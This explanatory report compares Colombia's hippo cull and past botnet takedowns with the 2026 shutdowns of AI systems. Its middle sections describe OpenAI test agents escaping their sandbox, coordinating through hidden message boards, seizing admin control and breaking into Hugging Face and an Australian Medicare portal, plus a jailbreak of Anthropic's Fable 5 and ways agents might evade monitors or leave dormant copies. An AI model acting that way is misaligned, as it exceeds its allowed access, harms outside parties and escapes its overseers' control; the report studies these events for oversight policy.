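Colombia declared the hippo an invasive species in 2022. In November 2023 the environment minister, Susana Muhamad, announced a plan to sterilise about 40 a year while the ministry studied export and killing. Castrations sped up, but Cornare managed only about a dozen a year. Although another Colombian court had already banned shooting the hippos, an administrative court in August 2024 gave the ministry three months to issue rules for eradicating them, because they were upsetting the region's ecological balance.

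The ministry did not approve a cull until 13 April 2026. AP (2026) reported that Irene Vélez, by then the acting environment minister, said the plan would affect up to 80 animals and that neutering hippos or moving them to zoos had been expensive and unsuccessful. The government then changed, and in July the incoming minister, Fabio Arjona, signalled that he would not have the hippos killed, according to *Hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar no serían sacrificados, aseguró ministro de Ambiente* (Pardo, 2026).

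Later that month a three-ton male appeared near Puerto Nare, in a river that 23 children use to get to school. Residents went to court, and a judge gave the state 60 days to remove it. Mahtani (2026) reported the case that September in *Two dozen children vs Pablo Escobar's hippo*. On 18 November, at about the time the deadline ran out, Arjona's ministry announced that over the next four months vets would euthanise ten hippos living near people, including the one at Puerto Nare. The ruling may well have helped change the minister's mind.

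Ten hippos are about half of the herd's yearly growth. MercoPress' *Colombia to euthanise hippos for the first time* (2026) puts the budget for this first phase at about 500 million pesos. The next phase needs more than 8 billion, which nobody has promised. The ministry was still looking for ways to avoid killing. On 24 November, El Espectador's *Minambiente insiste a zoológicos y bioparques del país para que acojan hipopótamos* (2026) reported that the ministry had urged 13 Colombian zoos and wildlife parks to take some of the animals.

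Within a week of the announcement, Cornare had received five *tutelas*, fast-track lawsuits in which anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. Noticias y Protagonistas' *Los animalistas entorpecen el plan de eutanasia de 10 hipopótamos en Colombia* (2026) describes one over alleged violations of the rights to a healthy environment, public participation, information and due process. According to Echeverri, the claimants also want Cornare to identify and mark the hippos it will kill.

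Asking an agency to identify the animals it plans to kill is reasonable, but Echeverri replies that staff can mark a hippo only by capturing it and cutting a piece from its ear, which is most of the work of euthanising it. He says staff already know which groups are dangerous. In early December the ministry said the plan was still in force.

### Why people grow attached

Jarić, Courchamp and colleagues (2020), in *The role of species charisma in biological invasions*, define charisma as the characteristics of a species, and people's perception of them, that shape how people feel and act towards it. They argue that charisma affects every stage of an invasion. People are more likely to import and release an attractive animal, and less willing to see it killed. Colombia also culls invasive lionfish and giant African snails, with far less protest than over its hippos.

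People tend to grow more attached to a new species over time. After some years they have stories about it and earn money from it, and their children don't remember the place without it. Université Paris-Saclay's *The affect of charisma in invasive species* gives the example of the prickly pear, a harmful invader in Europe that people now regard as part of the Mediterranean landscape. Delaying a campaign may therefore reduce public support for removal as well as raise its cost, while the population grows.

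This mechanism is plausible, but there is little measurement to support it. Jarić and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied the charisma of invasive species systematically, and their own evidence is mostly individual cases. Familiarity can also make people like an animal less, since those who live beside hippos see the damage they do.

Two brothers at Puerto Nare grew attached to the hippo within weeks. They first saw it on 27 July and were calling it Selmo by September, and their mother asked them not to grow too fond of it. A petition against killing it now describes Selmo's "curious eyes" and calls it part of the local ecosystem. Germán Jiménez, a wildlife biologist in Bogotá, sees the naming of hippos as a tactic of the animal rights lobby. Campaigners do use the names, but so did these children, who had to share a river with the hippo.

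### Advocates, residents and ecologists

Animal advocates argue that the hippos have a right to live and that people, who brought them to Colombia, should pay for a gentler solution. One fundraising page says the hippos are peaceful and have killed nobody in the country. The second claim appears to be true, but they have injured at least three people in the region, one of whom now uses a wheelchair, and hippos kill about 500 people a year in Africa. The ethical case for sterilisation is stronger than the safety case, because castrated hippos can still attack people.

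Residents are divided over the hippos. Some run boat tours to see them or sell things to the tourists, while farmers and fishermen face more of the danger and complain of lost bananas and frightened fish. The tour operators have a legitimate interest, but they don't need a growing herd. A few sterilised animals behind a good fence at Hacienda Nápoles, already a tourist attraction, could provide much of the same income. Subalusky and colleagues mention reports that people have moved hippos to new places, which a fence around the estate would not prevent.

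Most ecologists who have studied the herd want it gone. Each hippo grazes on land at night and carries up to 750 kilograms of carbon and nutrients a year into the water through its dung. A 2020 study found slightly more nutrients and cyanobacteria, which can kill fish, in lakes with hippos than in lakes without them. The larger concern is that a thousand hippos would harm manatees, otters and river turtles. That is a forecast, as the damage from the apple moth was, but the evidence for it is stronger because hippos are known to change rivers in Africa and nobody doubts that the herd is growing.

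A few ecologists would keep the hippos, as replacements for large grazing animals that died out in South America long ago or as a reserve population in case African hippos decline. The herd would make a poor reserve because all of it descends from one male and three females and must be badly inbred.

Nataly Castelblanco-Martínez, the biologist who led the rival growth model, also objects to the cost. She told The Rio Times that the hippos take resources away from Colombia's hundreds of endangered animals and distract officials from some 400 other invasive species. On that view, spending extra money and decades on sterilisation leaves less for animals that lack the hippos' public support and lawyers.

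## Two AI shutdowns of 2026: OpenAI's escaped agents and the order against Anthropic's models

Colombia has known about its hippos for decades and is still deciding what to do with them. In the summer of 2026, two American companies switched off AI systems much faster. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began stopping a group of misbehaving AI agents the day an alert led it to them, although some of its staff had seen the first signs nearly eight weeks earlier. Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models worldwide within hours of receiving a government letter and restored them 19 days later.

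### What OpenAI saw and when

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in which agents have to break into a piece of software. It turns off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and runs the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone and stay off the internet, but they could all reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents in training runs, and later in these tests, found that they could leave each other notes there and use it to get onto the internet. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the tests were scored. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

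The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note asking other agents for a file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
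| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Security staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face credentials online and broke into its systems | Hugging Face detected an attack |
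| 16–17 July | Continued working inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI needed another ten days to find everything it wanted to stop. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main one. It then found one more version with a little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. As with the rats on Lord Howe, the last ones were hard to find, even though OpenAI was searching its own computers.

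### Where the eight weeks went

Most of the delay came from staff failing to recognise what the agents' behaviour meant. Those who answered the alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. They had most of the facts they needed two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but judged that the tests could go on.

The team that responded on 5 July took the problem more seriously but treated it as an ordinary security breach. It closed the holes the agents had used, removed their credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, which incidentally erased the message board. It did not address the agents' tendency to look for such holes. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet connection were available, so the model had probably learned to use both. The tests resumed on 7 July,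 and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, so the cleanup had the same weakness as an eradication that leaves a species able to return.

OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning an AI model writes out as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to the tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the software using lessons from this incident. The software may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

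Poor internal communication made the recognition problem worse. The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the importance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using one in late May. OpenAI admits that it escalated early warnings badly, but it has not said who knew what or why the news did not reach those leaders. One likely reason is that staff saw agents passing notes as a matter for researchers who study model behaviour, and a crashed server as a matter for security staff. As with the agencies around Willapa Bay, each team handled part of the problem and no one was in charge of all of it.

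There is less evidence that anyone lacked the authority to act. OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone being overruled when they tried to stop the tests. On 27 June the on-call staff only "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, so it is unclear who would have decided if they had advised stopping. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, so the old rules were presumably vague.

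OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier, because they ran on its own computers, but a stop on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. When OpenAI did interrupt the tests on 5 July, it restarted them two days later because it had not understood the danger, and it could have done the same after an earlier stop. The answer to the third question of the delay test is clear. The delay allowed the agents to harm another company, but OpenAI never lost the ability to switch them off.

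The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI knew about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it. Many of the agents' runs also finished on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. The stop a week later ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

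No outsider is known to have contested that stop, and few had any reason to. Only a small number of OpenAI employees used the research model, so no customer lost a service. The disruption fell on OpenAI itself, which in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into a government system before the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June, a research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Twelve weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the scheme, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks after that.

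The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said no personal information was believed to be among them (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

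Albanese mostly objected to the delay. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken "way too long". It is unclear how much of the twelve weeks OpenAI spent unaware of the breach and how much it spent deciding what to say. The government caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show hold-ups in Canberra.

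Whatever the split, Australia had full authority over its own portal throughout and could have closed it in minutes, but it couldn't act against an intruder it hadn't noticed. Being told about the intruder in June would have been more useful than any new legal power.

### How much outsiders could check

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that from 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

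The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own response, so it can't show who was to blame for the delay. Nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later, after the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June. Everything known about those two events comes from OpenAI. The company admits several embarrassing mistakes, which makes its account believable in outline, but it is vague about who was responsible, referring only to "an internal team" and unnamed leaders.

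The team faced other limits. It spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that, when editing the report, it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. That concern is reasonable, but it gives readers a reason to want an investigator that companies can't turn away.

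### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If they can't, it expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

The new practice requires someone to justify continuing a test, whereas the old one seems to have required someone to justify stopping it. This change makes sense because pausing a test does little harm. OpenAI can restart a paused test the same afternoon, while Florida could not put back a healthy orange tree it had felled. By the same reasoning as for the apple moth campaign, if a needless pause does a thousandth as much harm as a breach, staff should pause whenever the chance of a breach is above one in a thousand.

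The rule might have made a difference on 27 June, when staff had confirmed that the alarm was real but let the tests continue. However, it applies only if someone classes the alert as severe, and that day's alert was for scanning inside the research network, which the responders evidently didn't consider severe. The rule also covers only work that OpenAI runs and monitors itself.

### A letter at 5:21 p.m.

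Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

The White House reportedly telephoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and demanded that it disable both models within roughly an hour and a half (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*). A letter from the US Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

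The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on. It therefore withdrew the models from everyone that evening, though its older models stayed available. Florida had felled healthy citrus trees for a similar reason.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the order was probably a misunderstanding and that the government had given no specific details of its concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI models, but said it should do so under a process set out in law.

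The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, and the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. The bureau had mostly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

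Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal authorities cited in the letter. One is a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and it fits poorly with a ban on every foreigner in the world. Another is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The main legal difficulty is whether using an AI model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably qualify. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

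The government could reply that a model's answers can give the technology away too. A foreign company that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate the original, a process called distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay responds that the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

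Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". A challenge would have had a fair chance of succeeding, particularly over users inside the United States, but judges tend to defer more to the government when it cites national security. No court had ruled on the question before the controls ended.

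### How dangerous Fable 5 was

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused because it put keeping the model on sale ahead of safety.

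Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

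These tests are good evidence that the demonstration was not alarming, although Anthropic ran them and had an obvious interest in the result. They are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the far more dangerous abilities of the underlying model, so officials could reasonably worry about a way around them even if the first person to find it got little of value. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of attacks, despite thousands of hours of trying.

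The government did not publish enough for outsiders to check its case against Fable 5 the way independent scientists had checked the apple moth forecast. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve it.

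To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The government got a real improvement, but the company might have made the same change in two weeks with the models still online.

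Members of Congress from both parties questioned how the bureau had acted. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Others suspected a grudge, which remains unproven, because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

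### The customer that sued

The order harmed people with no connection to the jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models' safety. Foreign researchers at Anthropic also lost access, and Rozenshtein points out that the company may have needed some of them to fix the problem.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

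The word "existential" seems too strong for the loss of a product that had been on sale for three days, when Anthropic's earlier models still worked. The harm would have been much greater if the government had acted a year after release, when thousands of companies relied on the models. The suit came eleven days after the shutdown, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Legion was also in a weaker position than the Florida homeowners. When a judge suspended the felling in Florida, the trees stayed standing while the case was argued. Fable 5 was already off when Legion sued, so Legion had to go without it while the court decided.

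### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case and did not bring its own. It has not publicly explained why, but several reasons are easy to infer.

Anthropic wanted its models back quickly, and negotiating was faster than going to court. Rozenshtein reported that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. When Legion sued, Anthropic repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, which would have been harder if Anthropic had sued too.

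Anthropic also knew from experience how slow a lawsuit could be. In late February and early March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued over the label in two courts, with mixed results. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. By then the dispute had lasted more than six months, while the talks over Fable 5 took eighteen days.

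Anthropic may have sued over the Pentagon's label because it had less to gain from talking than it did over the export order. The label came with an order for every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and negotiating its removal would have meant giving up limits on military use that the company had refused to drop. The export order concerned a technical fault that the company's engineers could repair.

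### Stopping a company and finding an agent

The Commerce Department could get two models shut down in an evening, on disputed legal grounds, because it could send its order to a known company. Anthropic controlled access to every copy its customers used, and it preferred to obey first and argue later. OpenAI was in an even better position to stop its own agents, since it needed no government order and there were no customers to consider. Yet the agents kept getting around its controls for nearly eight weeks after a team first saw them do so, because the people who could have stopped them didn't realise that they should.

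Faster orders would therefore not have helped in the OpenAI case. The useful improvements are better monitoring, a rule that unexplained alarms lead to a pause, and a person assigned to combine reports from different teams. For the Anthropic case, Rozenshtein and others want Congress to set standards for when the government may withdraw a model. Such standards might slow the next order but make it easier to defend.

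An order that works on Anthropic would do little about a copy of a model on someone else's computer. The owner of that computer might not know it was there. Even if officials found the owner and the owner deleted the copy, any others would keep running.

### What had not happened

Neither case involved spreading AI agents, which would have to establish themselves on machines outside their developer's control and multiply there. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only where Anthropic had made them available. OpenAI's agents came closer, since they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and on a machine used by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. But OpenAI describes the code on Hugging Face's servers as a small script that checked for new commands every five seconds. The model writing those commands ran at OpenAI, so the script would have been useless once OpenAI stopped the model.

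The number of agents rose on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches. The agents did not multiply by copying themselves, but use of the message board did spread from agent to agent. METR traces the main board to a single agent on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 had joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 within five days.

On 19 July, agents running on a different research model came across secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. Besides ending the tests, OpenAI therefore had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disable 311 of the storage areas they had used for messages, and rebuild much of the system.

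In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. This is only moderately reassuring, because it covers only what one company had found about its own models, and Australia had just waited twelve weeks to hear about a June intrusion.

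## Who may order spreading software stopped

If AI agents were running on strangers' computers, officials would have to find the machines and get permission to interfere with them, rather than send one company a letter as they did with Anthropic's models. Police and courts already do this with botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals or spies have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Like the trappers in Lombardy, investigators have to deal with private property, but they can sometimes reach all the infected computers at once.

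### From a secret application to a stop command

The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes how a takedown usually works in the United States:

1. Prosecutors apply to a judge without telling the people who run the botnet, who could otherwise move it or destroy evidence. They have to show a fair probability that the computers hold evidence of a crime or that someone used them to commit one.
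2. The judge issues a warrant, or a restraining order in a civil case. Investigators normally have 14 days to carry out a warrant.
3. Investigators seize the servers or internet names that the criminals use to send commands, and redirect the infected computers to a harmless server.
4. Sometimes they use that connection to stop or delete the software on the owners' machines.
5. They tell the owners, often afterwards and through internet providers. A judge can let them delay this, generally by up to 30 days.

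A company that a botnet has harmed can also sue and ask for an order, as Microsoft did against the Trickbot botnet in 2020.

In April 2011, US authorities for the first time stopped a botnet by replacing its control servers with their own. The botnet, Coreflood, recorded what people typed and helped criminals empty their bank accounts. According to the Department of Justice, it had been running for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. Infected computers regularly contacted a control server for instructions but kept stealing data if they got no answer, so switching off the servers would not have stopped the theft. The department seized five servers and 29 domain names, then set up a substitute server that sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop Coreflood. Owners could opt out.

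Getting legal authority to shut down the Coreflood botnet took only days. Krebs on Security (2011) dates the authority to seize the domain names to 11 April, and the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* dates the restraining order to 12 April. The botnet was off by 15 April. It later shrank by nearly 90 percent in the United States, partly because internet providers helped to trace and warn the owners of infected computers, and partly because Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade antivirus software. One hospital network had found it on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers.

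Coreflood was also an easy target. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that the software was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who had sent a command.

### One judge instead of 94

Until 2016, a federal judge could generally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 districts, and a large botnet is likely to have computers in all of them. The Department of Justice asked for a change in 2013, arguing that nobody could coordinate 94 warrants at once. After a three-year review, the amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect on 1 December 2016 (Coppage, *The New Rule 41*).

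One judge can now approve remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. Florida's canker inspectors had faced a similar problem with warrants until a court let them list many addresses in one application.

Prosecutors have since used the rule against Kelihos, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers that passed instructions to each other and had no central server to seize. Investigators fed false routing information into the network, and this information spread until the infected computers contacted only an FBI server.

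### Emotet and PlugX

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* counts about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. Just over 45,000 of them, or 3 percent, were in the United States. The botnet's several hundred servers were spread around the world, so the takedown needed authorities from eight countries, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

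The law firm Alston & Bird reports that on about 26 January 2021, foreign police replaced the Emotet files on some of these servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update, which cut them off from the criminals. In late April, a module from the German police removed Emotet from the computers, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021). Criminals had rebuilt the botnet by the end of the year. Clearing the computers did nothing to prevent reinfection, just as clearing an island of rats does not stop more from arriving by ship.

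PlugX was a spying tool that hackers working for the Chinese government had used since at least 2014. The French security company Sekoia found its control server in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested to make sure it would not harm anything else. The FBI got the first of nine warrants in August 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Nine 14-day warrants cover 126 days, so investigators probably renewed them one after another until the last expired on 3 January 2025. Officials kept the operation secret until that month, The Record reported, so some owners may not have known for months that the FBI had deleted PlugX from their computers.

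| Botnet | Computers | In use since | Dates of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | More than 2 million over its lifetime | About 2001 | Order on 11–12 April 2011, stopped by 15 April |
| Emotet | About 1.6 million | 2014 | Cut off about 26 January 2021, removed in late April |
| PlugX | About 4,258 cleared in the US | 2014 or earlier | First warrant in August 2024, last expired 3 January 2025 |

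The courts caused little of the delay. Each botnet ran for years before investigators had both a case and a technical way to stop it. With PlugX, 11 months passed between Sekoia's discovery of the server and the first American warrant.

### Five million wrong addresses

Fast, secret orders can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the malware. No-IP, a Nevada company, gives a fixed internet name to computers whose numerical address keeps changing, such as one connected to a home security camera. Microsoft found that criminals were using the service to control infected computers. Boscovich (2014), in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, writes that Microsoft applied for a one-sided order on 19 June 2014 and the judge granted it a week later. On 30 June Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains.

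Microsoft meant to block 18,472 names and let all other traffic through, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*. Its servers couldn't handle the volume, and nearly five million names stopped working. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. Some apartment complexes lost the use of their security cameras.

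No-IP had all its domains back by 3 July, and the two companies settled within a week. Microsoft blamed a technical error and accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

The digital rights group EFF puts much of the blame on the one-sided hearing. Microsoft had a good reason to keep the case secret from the criminals, but No-IP was unlikely to warn them and could have told the judge how many innocent customers it had. Microsoft's application had left open whether No-IP had any. Microsoft answered that No-IP had done too little about numerous reports of abuse. Even if true, that did not justify keeping No-IP out of the hearing.

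Unlike Florida's tree crews, Microsoft knew which names it wanted to block. It cut off the others by mistake, but could undo that within days.

A hearing with No-IP present might have taken longer than a week. The delay would have mattered little against malware that criminals had been using for at least a year, but it could matter a lot against software that multiplies quickly. If the copies of an AI agent doubled every day, 1,000 would become 128,000 in a week.

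### Using the same methods on AI agents

If AI agents had hacked into other people's computers, a judge could probably approve a similar operation against them. The main legal doubt is whether anyone would have committed a crime. The Rule 41 provision for botnets applies when investigators are looking into a violation of US hacking law, which requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If nobody meant the agents to spread, prosecutors might struggle to name an offence. A judge would probably still accept that investigators need to search the computers before they can rule out a human culprit.

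Whether a shutdown would work technically is more doubtful. Investigators stopped Coreflood with a single command because every infected computer contacted servers that they could seize. The script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers had the same weakness. An agent with its own copy of the model weights would need no control server, and it might ignore a stop command or change how it communicated after the first attempt. Like trappers, investigators might then have to isolate the machines one by one, at a rate limited by their staff.

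The authorities would also have to find every copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that hostile AI systems might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once the authorities relax their restrictions. It therefore separates containing the agents from removing the threat, and argues that containment should continue until removal is complete.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

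On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a shutdown power written for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

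Covered companies would have to be able to shut the system down, stop it from answering, and cut off all users or particular accounts. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The government could issue an order after any of these incidents:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage;
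- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of these requires actual harm, so officials could act early if they knew what was happening. But they would have to wait for an incident to occur, even if the risk of one was credible.

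The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, notify its users, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then verify this, and Congress would receive a report.

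A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to decide, and its silence would count as a refusal, so a company could be shut down for a week before getting an answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and doesn't mention a stay, although federal appeals courts can ordinarily grant one. Customers would have no right to petition under the bill, so a company like Legion LegalTech would have to rely on the AI developer to object.

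Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine equals the daily revenue of a system that earns $7.3 billion a year. A company with a much more profitable system might lose less money by defying an order than by obeying it, at least until the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene.

The bill would still improve on the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic by giving officials a clear list of grounds for acting and the company a clear way to object. Groups that campaign for AI safety welcomed the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

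### What the bill would miss

The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which helped to prompt it. Incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke in during a test. Officials could have argued that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption still applied.

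The definition of a covered company may also be too narrow. Read literally, it includes only a company that offered the particular system to others and earned $500 million from that system the year before. That would leave out OpenAI's unreleased research model and Anthropic's Fable 5, which was too new to have earned anything the year before. A court might read the definition more broadly, and CISA could correct it in its required annual update, but it would be safer for Congress to fix it before the bill becomes law.

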